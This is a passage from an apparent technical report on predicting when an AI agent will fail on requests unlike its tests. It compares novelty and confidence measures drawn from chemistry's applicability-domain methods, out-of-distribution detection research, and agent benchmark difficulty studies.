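| Difficulty estimated from actual results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

Both types of feature clearly help, and the rubric beats the embedding on three of the four benchmarks. But the embeddings and most of the rubric ratings relied on a correct solution, which a benchmark designer has but a deployer facing a new request does not. The row that uses only the task description is closer to the deployer's situation, and on GSO it does no better than using no information about the task.

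Ge and colleagues also trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth. With SWE-bench Pro held out, AUROC was 0.667 for embeddings and 0.696 for the rubric, against 0.571 for a prediction that ignored the tasks. With GSO held out, AUROC was 0.724, 0.743 and 0.637, respectively. Adding the embedding to the rubric made the predictions worse in both cases. These results may slightly overstate how well the rubric works, because the researchers hand-picked its 15 features from a list of 28 for their usefulness across these same benchmarks.

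### Why a constant prediction can score 0.715

In the table's first row, a method that uses no information about the tasks scores around 0.7, although guessing should score 0.5. It does better than guessing because the attempts come from many agents, some better than others.

Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent attempt the same ten tasks. The strong agent completes eight and the weak agent completes two. A predictor that assigns every task the same difficulty will always forecast a higher chance of success for the strong agent. Matching each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 64 of them, the strong agent succeeded and the weak agent failed, so the forecasts are in the right order. In 32, both attempts belong to the same agent and the forecasts tie, which counts as half. In the other four, the order is wrong. The AUROC is therefore (64 + 16)/100, or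 0.80, even though the predictor does not distinguish between tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer show this algebraically. Each forecast depends on the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, so if every task has the same predicted difficulty, it cancels out when forecasts are compared. The AUROC is then the chance that the agent behind a random success is more able than the agent behind a random failure, which is 0.715 in their data. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises the AUROC to 0.806, although this still doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

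This criticism does not invalidate Ge and colleagues' results, because they report the uninformative prediction's score alongside their own. Their 0.840 on SWE-bench Verified should be compared with that prediction's 0.718, not with 0.5. A deployer can avoid the problem by calculating AUROC on one agent's attempts only, since a constant prediction then scores exactly 0.5.

### Results across 17 benchmarks

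Krsteski and Meyer measured the features more directly using rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated. They measured each task's difficulty relative to others in its benchmark, so a predictor could not score well just by recognising the benchmark. Their data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work.

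Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out its reasoning about each task's description. The researchers computed embeddings from this reasoning and measured its *entropy*, meaning how uncertain smaller language models were when predicting each next word. The full feature set also included structural properties, information about the benchmark, and the disagreement between five such models.

| Features | Rank correlation, benchmarks included in training | Rank correlation, unseen benchmark |
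|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The embeddings did barely better than text length on familiar benchmarks and were almost useless on unseen ones. The full set of features did much better but still lost nearly half its correlation on unseen benchmarks. In a separate comparison of fitting methods, a linear method using all the features correctly ordered pairs of tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The most flexible method ranked first on familiar benchmarks and last on unseen ones.

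The 0.107 probably understates what embeddings can do. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested them on *Messier*, a larger collection of agent results. Embeddings of the task instructions themselves reached a correlation of 0.263 within benchmarks, and 0.298 with more information, including the correct answer. Those tests used random splits, so they don't show whether the correlation would hold on an unseen benchmark. Without adjusting for the benchmark, they found that knowing only which benchmark a task came from predicted difficulty with a correlation of 0.465, and adding embeddings of the instructions raised it only to 0.484.

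Rubric ratings seem to carry over to new tasks better than embeddings do. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, so differences in ability between models could not inflate the AUROC. On questions like those in training, predictors averaged 0.84 with rubric ratings and 0.81 with embeddings. On unseen types of task, the averages were 0.81 and 0.74. On entirely unseen benchmarks, the average fell to 0.75 with ratings and dropped much further with embeddings. The language models were answering questions rather than acting as agents. The embeddings were also simple averages of word vectors, so a modern embedding might narrow the gap.

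Topic similarity is therefore weak evidence about difficulty, though low similarity can still show that a request is about something else entirely. An embedding would probably separate the department head's request to renegotiate a cleaning contract from the tested invoices. Requests on a familiar topic that need different work are harder to detect, and for those a company needs features tied to the ways the agent could fail.

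### Features for the credit note

The company might look for such features by checking which ones correlated with failure in its 500 tests. This would identify the number of invoice lines, since the agent did worse on longer invoices, but it would miss currency, because every test was in euros and a feature that never varies can't correlate with anything. Yet features that never varied often mark the limits of the validated scope. The company has to find them from its knowledge of the work, much as chemists rely on expert judgment to define a mechanism. It can ask its accountants what would change the steps of a task or its right outcome.

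Suppose the credit note has three lines. The company could compare it with the tests as follows:

| Feature | Tested invoices | Credit note | Outside the tested range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Goods and services from a supplier | The same | No |
| Number of lines | 1 to 40 | 3 | No |
| Amount | Up to €5,000 | 900 francs, well under the limit | No |
| Effect on what the company owes | Increases it | Reduces it | Yes |
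| Currency | Euros | Swiss francs | Yes |

A detector that used only the first three features would accept the credit note, but adding either of the last two would lead it to flag the note. A language model could fill in those last two features from the document if the company wrote the questions into a rubric.

A general-purpose rubric might not detect that a task falls outside the company's tests. Ge and colleagues rate how unusual a task is on a scale from 1, for a very common pattern, to 5, for a rare or novel one. Credit notes are common in accounting, so a model using that scale would probably give this one a low score, but the company needs to know whether the task is unusual compared with its own 500 tests. An estimate of the task's difficulty could also be low even though the tests never covered it, because a credit note is easy for any bookkeeper and may be easy for the agent too.

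More features also bring more false alarms. If the company recorded the supplier's name as a feature, every new supplier would look unfamiliar, even though the work is the same. The company should leave out properties it has good reason to think make no difference.

Like the dihydroxybenzenes, the €2,300 invoice with the conflicting bank details would pass all of these checks. Ge and colleagues had an agent explore the software before any attempt at the task, which suggests a remedy. The gain in their experiments was small. On SWE-bench Pro, adding the agent's findings to ratings of the task description raised AUROC from 0.718 to 0.735. With invoices, though, the company knows exactly which fact to look for. A program with read-only access to the ledger could compare the two account numbers before the invoice agent can pay anyone, and record the result as another feature of the task.

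## Measuring how far a request lies from the tested tasks

Once a company has chosen its features, it can treat each tested task as a point with one coordinate per feature. A new request is another point, and a novelty measure scores how far it lies from the tested tasks. In a 2005 review, Joanna Jaworska and colleagues sorted chemists' measures into four groups, based on ranges, geometric shapes, distances and probability densities.

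An example with two features shows how the measures differ. Suppose a company tests an IT support agent on 500 requests from staff. For each request, a language model uses a rubric to estimate how many tool calls the agent will need and how many systems it will touch. The estimates average 12 tool calls (standard deviation 4) and 5 systems (standard deviation 2). The company *standardises* both features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts them on the same scale. Requests that need more tool calls usually touch more systems, and the correlation between the two features is 0.8.

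Two new requests each need 18 tool calls. Setting up accounts for a new employee involves 8 systems, which puts it at (1.5, 1.5). Correcting a long list of access rights involves only 2 systems, which puts it at (1.5, −1.5). The tests include many tasks like the account setup, but none with so many calls to so few systems.

### Ranges and convex hulls

A *bounding box* accepts a request if every feature lies between a lower and an upper limit. The limits can be the lowest and highest values in the tests, or they can be closer together. If the company sets them at −2 and 2, the box covers 4 to 20 tool calls and 1 to 9 systems, and it accepts both requests. Because a box checks each feature separately, it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

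Narrow limits also cause more false alarms as the number of features grows. If each of ten unrelated features has limits that include 95% of the tests, only about 60% of the tests (0.95^10) will fall within the limits for all ten.

Rotating the box helps detect unusual combinations of feature values. *Principal component analysis* does this by replacing the original features with uncorrelated combinations of them. In this example, one combination reflects the size of the job and the other reflects the mismatch between calls and systems. The access-rights request is 4.7 standard deviations from the average mismatch, so a rotated box flags it.

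A *convex hull* follows the tests more closely. With two features, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all 500 points. Formally, a request x is inside the hull if

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

for some weights that are all zero or positive and add up to 1, where x₁ to xₙ are the tested tasks. The boundary itself serves as the cut-off. If the two features are roughly normally distributed, the access-rights request will almost certainly fall outside. But the hull also includes any empty space between the tests. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. A single odd test can also stretch the hull a long way.

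### Mahalanobis distance and leverage

Both requests are 2.12 units from the average test in a straight line. *Mahalanobis distance* tells them apart because it takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the tests and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two standardised features a and b with correlation r, the formula reduces to

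D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

For the access-rights request, this gives (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36, or 22.5. For the new employee's accounts, it gives (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36, or 2.5. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of tasks like those tested will have a D² below 5.99, so the company can use that as its cut-off. It would then flag the access-rights request and accept the other. The cut-off rises with the number of features and is 18.3 for ten features.

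Many chemists use *leverage* instead, a quantity from linear regression that shows how strongly a case in a given position would pull on the fitted line:

h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

X is the table of training features with an added column of ones, and x has a 1 added to match. The usual warning value is three times the average leverage of the training cases, or 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of features and n is the number of training cases. With two features and 500 training cases, the warning value is 0.018. The access-rights request has a leverage of 0.047, which is above the warning value, and the new employee's accounts have a leverage of 0.007, which is below it.

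Leverage ranks requests exactly as Mahalanobis distance does, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), but it has a different cut-off. In this example, the leverage warning value corresponds to a D² of about 8, so a request with a D² of 7 would fail the Mahalanobis check but pass the leverage check.

Both measures assume that the tested tasks form a single cluster around their average, so they can fail badly if the tasks fall into separate groups.

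### Nearest neighbours

Suppose half of the 500 tests had been password problems that took about 8 calls in 3 systems, and half had been new-employee accounts that took about 16 calls in 7 systems, with the same overall averages and standard deviations as before. On the standardised scale, the two groups would be centred at (−0.97, −0.97) and (0.97, 0.97), and each would fill a circle with a radius of 0.5.

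An employee then moves to another department, and the agent has to change their accounts, which takes 12 calls in 5 systems. This request is exactly at the average, (0, 0), so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and its leverage is 0.002, the lowest possible value. It is also inside the bounding box and the convex hull. But the nearest test is at least 0.87 units away, and none of the tests involved a transfer.

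A *k-nearest-neighbours* measure finds this gap. It averages the distance from the request to the k closest tests:

d(x) = (‖x − x₍₁₎‖ + … + ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖) / k

where x₍₁₎ is the closest test, x₍₂₎ the next closest, and so on. To set a cut-off, the company can calculate the same average for each tested task, using the other tests as neighbours, and take the 95th percentile. With k = 5, most of the tested tasks would score below 0.1, so the transfer request would be far over the cut-off.

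The company could also keep Mahalanobis distance and measure from the centre of each group separately. The transfer request's squared distance from the nearer centre would then be about 30. But the company would have to know that the tests fell into two groups, which it doesn't need to know to use nearest neighbours.

Nearest-neighbour distance also has weaknesses. With k = 1, one odd test makes any request near it look familiar. A single cut-off may be too strict where the tests are sparse and too loose where they are dense. Irrelevant features also add to the distance.

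For molecules, chemists usually compare lists of structural fragments. The *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either, so two molecules that share 30 of 50 fragments score 0.6. The cut-off for counting a molecule as close enough to the tested ones varies widely. *ProfhEX*, a platform that predicts unwanted effects of drug molecules, requires a similarity above 0.7 to a training molecule. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity*, which concerns an enzyme in blood clotting, accepts anything above about 0.41. It derives this cut-off from the average nearest-neighbour distance among the molecules used to develop the model, plus three standard deviations.

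### Kernel density

*Kernel density estimation* places a small hill over each test and adds up their heights:

f(x) ∝ K((x − x₁)/b) + … + K((x − xₙ)/b)

K is the shape of the hill and b, the *bandwidth*, is its width. Schultz and colleagues use a hill that falls to zero at distance b, and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1:

d = 1 − f(x) / (highest value of f among the training cases)

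A request in the most densely tested region scores 0. A request scores 0.9 where the density is a tenth of that peak, and 1 where no test lies within the bandwidth. The transfer request would score 1 with any bandwidth below 0.87. A request near a single isolated test would score close to 1, because one test adds little to the density, but it would count as familiar under a measure based only on the nearest neighbour.

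The results depend on the bandwidth. Density is also hard to estimate with many features because the points become too sparse. Schultz and colleagues increased the number of features in one data set from 25 to as many as 1,000 and found that performance was best with 25 or 50. It dropped only modestly even with 1,000, but they recommend selecting features first.

### Comparing the measures on chemicals

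*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara et al., 2012) applied these measures to two models that predict how much a chemical builds up in living things. Each model used five descriptors. One set of 95 test chemicals resembled the training data, and another set of 108, from a different source, was less similar. For each measure, the researchers counted the flagged chemicals and subtracted the model's typical error on the rest from its typical error on the flagged ones. A positive difference means that the model did worse on the flagged chemicals, as expected if the measure works.

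The table shows the results for the 108 less similar chemicals, with error gaps in log units.

| Measure | Model 2: flagged | Model 2: error gap | Model 5: flagged | Model 5: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 2 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Rotated bounding box | 3 | 1.53 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.37 | 21 | 0.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 0.16 | 6 | −0.28 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 13 | 1.34 | 7 | 0.13 |
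| Density | 46 | 0.37 | 47 | 0.46 |

No measure was best for both models. On Model 2, nearest neighbours offered the best compromise between accuracy and the number of chemicals kept. The model explained 62% of the variation among all 108 chemicals, and 75% after the researchers removed the 13 that nearest neighbours flagged. Removing the 46 flagged by density raised the figure to 77%. On Model 5, removing the chemicals flagged by nearest neighbours raised the figure only from 63% to 66%. Removing those flagged by density raised it to 81%, but density again flagged more than two-fifths of the chemicals. Mahalanobis distance did worst, and on Model 5 the chemicals it flagged were easier to predict than the rest.

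The test sets are too small to establish a general ranking of the measures. Removing a single chemical from the Model 2 results raises the explained variation from 62% to 68%, so a measure's apparent success can depend largely on whether it flags that chemical.

The cut-off mattered as much as the measure. Sahigara and colleagues tried five cut-off rules on Model 2, using straight-line distance from the average, and flagged between 1 and 36 of the 108 chemicals depending on the rule. They chose the 95th percentile of the training distances.

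Some chemists combine several measures. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods to Evaluate Cardiotoxicity* considers discarding a chemical only if it falls outside the domain on all five of these measures: a box, a rotated box, leverage, distance from the centre and nearest neighbours. The IT company's transfer request would pass under this rule because it would fall outside on only one of them. Flagging any request that falls outside on at least one measure would catch the transfer, but it would also produce the false alarms of all five.

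Chemists still have no standard method for defining a model's domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone System Disruption* found that 32 models, about 37% of those it covered, did not explicitly define one.

### Whether errors grow with distance

Using any of these measures to predict failure assumes that a model does worse on cases further from its data. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tested this on 20 in-house data sets on molecular activity. They repeatedly held some molecules back, trained a model on the others and compared its errors with several possible warning signs. The two useful signs were a molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity to it. The pattern didn't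 depend on the type of model or descriptor, and it held even when the similarity measure used different descriptors from the model.

The pattern was weaker for many of the more diverse training sets. A later paper from the same laboratory, *The relative importance of domain applicability metrics for estimating prediction errors*, reports that the most informative measure also varies with the diversity of the training set. Distance may therefore be less useful for an agent tested on many kinds of work than for an agent with one narrow job.

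In the thrombin study, the cut-off placed 962 of the 1,038 test molecules inside the domain. The model explained 60% of the variation among those molecules and none among the 76 outside. But performance declined gradually as similarity fell, rather than only at the cut-off. When the researchers divided the test set into quarters by similarity, the model explained 26% of the variation in the least similar quarter, then 49%, 73% and 75% in the increasingly similar quarters. Most molecules in the least similar quarter were inside the domain, so a deployer who relied on the 60% figure would be too confident about them.

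Similarity was much less useful in *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*. Discarding the 75% of molecules least similar to the training set reduced the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60. A deployer who filtered requests this way would refuse three-quarters of them for a small reduction in error.

Schultz and colleagues tested kernel density on four materials datasets, including steels and superconductors, and one artificial dataset. They trained four types of model on each and held back both random cases and whole clusters of similar ones. They counted a case as in-domain if the model's prediction for it was better than guessing the average. For each of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, they calculated the average precision, which is the share of accepted cases that were in-domain, averaged over the possible cut-offs.

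Density had higher average precision than accepting every case in all 20 comparisons. For a random forest that predicted how atoms diffuse through metals, average precision was 0.95 with density and 0.57 when accepting every case. For a random forest on superconductor data, the figures were 0.79 and 0.62. The smallest improvement was 0.08, for another type of model on the superconductor data.

These figures measure how well density ranks the cases, but the cut-offs were less successful. Schultz and colleagues chose each cut-off to balance precision against *recall*, the share of in-domain cases that the detector accepts. In 7 of the 20 combinations, the cut-off accepted practically every case, giving a recall of 1.00 and a precision no better than having no detector. A deployer would need to set a required precision instead, which they also allow for.

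Beating a guess of the average is also an easy standard to meet. When the researchers required errors on the artificial data to be four times smaller, precision was 0.97 but recall fell from 0.86 to 0.73. When they required errors a hundred times smaller, precision fell to 0.19. Density can therefore help identify where a model is useless, but it is much less helpful for finding where the model is almost exactly right.

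Schultz and colleagues also divided the cases into ten groups by density score and checked each group's typical error. Their detector separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. They attribute part of this result to how they formed the groups, and choosing the cut-off on the same data may also have inflated it. Still, averaging over a group removes much of the luck in individual errors, so distance may be more useful for identifying which kinds of task go badly than for predicting the result of one request.

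### Far but correct, near but wrong

Even where errors grow with distance on average, many cases don't follow the trend. In Sahigara and colleagues' comparison, five measures flagged one chemical that Model 2 predicted well. Such a flag is a false alarm for a deployer who wants to predict failure, but not for one who wants to find untested work.

Modern neural networks often succeed far from their training data. Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* compares models that predict how strongly molecules act on 37 proteins with a network that classifies photographs. Errors on molecules grew with distance from the training set for every model and distance measure the company used. The network's performance on photographs was unrelated to how much their pixels differed from those of the nearest training image. Variational AI sells drug-design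 software, so it has an interest in showing that models can work far from known molecules.

The comparison partly reflects a poor choice of features. Two photographs with the same pattern of light and dark have a small pixel distance even if one shows a Persian cat and the other an electric fan. The network had learned to recognise properties that pixel distance does not capture. Similarly, a language model can handle a request worded unlike any test, so a company that measures distance by wording may flag many requests the agent would complete correctly.

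The opposite exception, in which two molecules have nearly the same structure but very different effects, is more dangerous. Chemists call this an *activity cliff*. The halogenated esters mentioned earlier behave much like this, since moving one atom can make them far more toxic. Such a molecule will score as familiar on a similarity measure, and a model that predicts from similar structures will probably give it the wrong value.

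Changing one word in a request can change what an agent should do while barely changing the request's measured distance from the tested tasks. Suppose the tests for an IT support agent included many requests like "Give Maria access to the payroll folder until Friday", and the agent granted access at once and scheduled its removal. A new request reads "Give Maria access to the payroll folder from Friday". It needs the same number of calls to the same systems, and its text embedding will be almost identical. If the agent grants access at once, as it did in every test, Maria can read the payroll files before Friday.

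Checking the results of nearby tests, much as the Salmonella program's reliability index does, can help when the tests include both sides of a cliff. If the agent failed three of the five tests nearest to a request, the company should not be reassured by the short distance. But if every test used "until", the agent would have passed all the nearby tests, and the company would need a feature that records when access should start.

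### Distances inside a neural network

Machine-learning researchers often let a neural network provide the features. Before an image classifier chooses a label, it converts the picture into a list of numbers, and images with the same label usually get similar lists. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed measuring the Mahalanobis distance from a new image's list to the average list for each label, and using the smallest:

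s(x) = −min꜀ (e(x) − μ꜀) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ

where e(x) is the list for image x and μ꜀ is the average for label c. The minus sign makes unfamiliar images score lower. Having one centre per label avoids the problem with the password and new-employee groups. In 2022, Yiyou Sun and colleagues used the distance to the nearest training images instead, which doesn't require each label to form a single cloud.

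Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such methods are fundamentally flawed because they measure whether an input produces unusual features, while the user wants to know whether it comes from a different source. An input from a different source can produce familiar features, because training a network to separate known labels doesn't require it to learn any other distinctions. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

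They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. To find how well any distance measure could do, they trained a simple classifier on the networks' features, using both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two on the harder image sets, so the features either lacked the necessary information or held it in a form the classifier could not use.

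Irrelevant features also made detection worse. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished one set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others. The company faces the same problem with its own features, because it can't learn from tests of familiar work which differences will matter in unfamiliar work.

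Hand-picked features make the missing-information problem easier to avoid. A company can record whether a document is an invoice or a credit note, even if every test used an invoice. A text embedding may not preserve that difference, because the people who trained it may have had no reason to make it do so.

Density models learn how probable each input is without needing labels, but that probability can be an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar. In 2018 and 2019, several groups, including Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, found that such models could assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate density. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect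 a different coin.

Researchers have since proposed many corrections, but Li and colleagues conclude that density models, including newer diffusion models, still have fundamental limitations as detectors. Schultz and colleagues' better results are compatible with this conclusion because they estimated density from selected measurements in tables rather than from raw images. They have not tested the method on text. They suggest that it might work on a neural network's internal features, but Li and colleagues' objections would apply there.

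With language models, it is also unclear which data to measure distance from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that these models go through several stages of training, often on undisclosed data. A coding instruction in an unusual format might resemble the text from the first stage but not the instructions used later. Detectors that need samples of the training data therefore have nothing reliable to compare a request with. A company can measure distance from its own tests instead, but a large distance then shows only that the company hasn't tested similar work, even though the model may have seen plenty of it in training.

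### Whether a detector can be learned at all

Li and colleagues criticise particular families of detectors. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which builds on a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) ask when any algorithm could learn out-of-distribution detection. They use the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which a task is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples from any data source under consideration, will very probably get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error. They derive a necessary condition for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable, then prove that such detection is not learnable in several settings.

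The algorithm is given only familiar examples, which don't show what out-of-scope requests will look like. Suppose two companies run identical tests. At one, most out-of-scope requests will look like the longest tested jobs, so the best detector flags long jobs, even though this causes some false alarms. At the other, they will look like the shortest jobs, so the best detector flags short ones. Because the tests are identical, the algorithm produces the same detector for both companies, and that detector can't be the best for each.

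Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In the example, the conflict disappears if out-of-scope requests never look like tested ones, because a detector can then flag any request that differs from the tested ones. Choosing suitable features can make this more likely, just as recording the currency separated the credit note from the tested invoices.

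*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results depend on a strict definition of learning. *Uniform* learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every data source under consideration, while *non-uniform* learnability allows the number to depend on the source. Several cases that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases. But a deployer with a non-uniform guarantee still doesn't know how many tests are enough, because the number depends on requests the deployer hasn't seen.

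### Distance as a check on confidence

Distance is still useful to a deployer even though Klingspohn and colleagues found that confidence measures rank predictions better, because confidence can become unreliable far from the data. *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* examined ensembles, groups of models that predict the same property. For molecules with little or no similarity to the training set, the models' predictions varied less, so the ensemble looked more certain and its disagreement did not reveal large errors. A measure based on similarity to all the training molecules did identify them.

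Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, tested this use of distance more broadly. For models that output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, they used a nearest-neighbours measure to classify new molecules as inside or outside the domain. The test molecules came from later dates or different structural clusters than the training data, and were drawn from public data and the records of the agrochemical company Syngenta. In most cases, the uncertainty estimates matched the actual errors better inside the domain than outside.

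Hosni and colleagues found that the reported error margins became less trustworthy with distance. This differs from finding that predictions get worse, because a model could make larger errors on unfamiliar molecules and still be reliable about its uncertainty if it reported wider margins to match. So if the IT support agent forecasts a 90% chance of completing the access-rights job, the company should check how far the job is from the tests before relying on that number.

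## Using confidence and disagreement between models

The request to give Maria access to the payroll folder "from Friday" is very close to the requests in the IT support agent's tests, which all said "until". The company could still find the problem by having the agent write five plans before it changes anything. If three plans grant access at once and two wait until Friday, the agent has no settled answer, even though the wording is familiar. Confidence measures use this kind of information from the model's answers as well as the features of the case.

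### Class probability and standard deviation

Many classifiers produce a *class probability*, an estimate of the chance that a case belongs to a given class. If a model gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being toxic, it predicts "toxic" with an implied 5% chance of error. At 0.55, it makes the same prediction with an implied 45% chance of error. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, which concerns proteins that pump substances out of cells, counts a molecule as out of domain if its probability falls between 0.4 and 0.6.

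A model that predicts a quantity, such as a lethal concentration, often has no such probability. Chemists can instead train several models, called an *ensemble*, and calculate the standard deviation of their predictions:

s = √( [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_N − ȳ)²] / (N − 1) )

Here y₁ to y_N are the N models' predictions for one case, and ȳ is their average. The models may be trained with the same method on different random samples of the training data, or with different methods on the same data.

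Suppose five models predict the toxicity of two chemicals in log units:

| Chemical | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.76 |

The averages are identical, but for chemical B the highest and lowest predictions are 2 log units apart, a hundredfold difference in concentration.

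### Twelve models of one kind of toxicity

*Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis* (Tetko, Sushko and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this spread predicts errors. Several research groups had built eleven models of how strongly chemicals slow the growth of *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled freshwater organism. The average of the eleven served as a twelfth model. The training set had 644 chemicals, and the two validation sets had 449 in total.

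The researchers compared 14 measures of six types. For each of the 12 models, they ranked the measures by how well they separated small errors from large ones. The table shows each measure's average rank on the validation chemicals.

| Measure | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation across the eleven models | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation across 100 neural networks | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation across 542 nearest-neighbour models | 4.1 |
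| Standard deviation across 192 nearest-neighbour models | 5.3 |
| Best nearest-neighbour distance | 5.4 |
| Better of two leverage measures | 6.3 |
| Better of two Tanimoto measures | 6.8 |
| Similarity of the neural networks' predictions to those for a training chemical | 9.4 |
| Distance specific to one regression method | 11.5 |

The four standard deviations took the top four places, and the spread across the eleven models was the best measure for 11 of the 12 models, but the size of the advantage varied. On the training chemicals, the neural-network model had an average error of 0.19 log units where the eleven models agreed most and 0.78 where they agreed least. With a nearest-neighbour distance, the corresponding errors were 0.31 and 0.57. But on the validation chemicals, the two measures did about equally well for this model.

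The spread was good for ranking, but it was not a good forecast of how large the errors would be. After calibration on the training data, the spread across the eleven models implied a typical error of 0.65 log units on the first validation set, averaged over the 12 models, but the actual figure was 0.49.

Tetko and colleagues also found that the spread of one group of models' predictions could rank the errors of another group. The neural networks' disagreement ranked the errors of a simple equation with two descriptors, where distance from the average chemical had failed. All the models tended to do well or badly on the same chemicals, so the researchers concluded that accuracy depended mainly on the training data, not the method.

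The spread also rose on unfamiliar chemicals. In two large lists of industrial chemicals, the standard deviation of the neural networks' predictions exceeded 1 log unit for more than a quarter of the molecules, compared with two of the 1,093 molecules used to build the final model. This seems to conflict with the finding that ensembles can agree more closely on molecules unlike any in the training set. The type of model may explain some of the difference, because neural networks can extrapolate in different directions, while the trees in a random forest can only return averages of values in their training data.

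### Why confidence usually beats distance

*Applicability Domains for Classification Problems* (Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar comparison for mutagenicity, using 29 models from 12 research groups and the average of all 29. Measures based on agreement between the models again did best. They identified 30% to 60% of the molecules for which predictions were about 90% accurate, roughly the rate at which different laboratories agree on the test result.

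*Applicability domain of QSAR models* (Sushko, 2011) gives a fuller account of the gap. For five of the models, accuracy was 93% to 96% on the 500 test molecules with the most reliable predictions by one such measure. On the 181 with the least reliable predictions, it was 48% to 61%, not much better than a coin toss. Leverage could not identify a group of molecules on which any model reached 90% accuracy.

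Sushko attributes the difference to activity cliffs, which distance measures can't detect. Models that have learned something about a cliff may place its edge in slightly different positions and will then disagree about molecules near it. The five plans for Maria's request can disagree for a similar reason, if the agent sometimes accounts for "from" and sometimes follows the more common pattern.

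Distance from the training data can also raise false alarms that confidence avoids. Klingspohn and colleagues point out that a molecule may be far from all the training data but also far from the decision boundary, on the correct side. A novelty measure flags this molecule even though it is easy to classify.

They extended the mutagenicity comparison to ten data sets and six types of classifier. For each type, every confidence measure had a better average rank than every novelty measure, though the absolute differences were modest. On a mutagenicity data set, a random forest scored an AUROC of 0.87 with class probabilities and 0.81 with the best novelty measure. Ordering the predictions at random would have scored about 0.80, so the novelty measure added almost nothing. The random score is this high because the classifier assigned most molecules to the right class, which also raises this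 AUROC.

Confidence measures helped little where the classifier was poor. On the Liver data set, the random forest scored 0.59 with class probabilities and 0.58 with the best novelty measure. Confidence measures are therefore likely to help a deployer least on the tasks where the agent performs worst.

The study's design also favoured confidence over distance measures. Klingspohn and colleagues split nine of the ten data sets at random, so most test molecules probably resembled some of the training molecules, leaving little for a distance measure to detect. The results are therefore good evidence about hard cases similar to those tested, but weaker evidence about requests unlike any test.

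### Choosing between probability and spread

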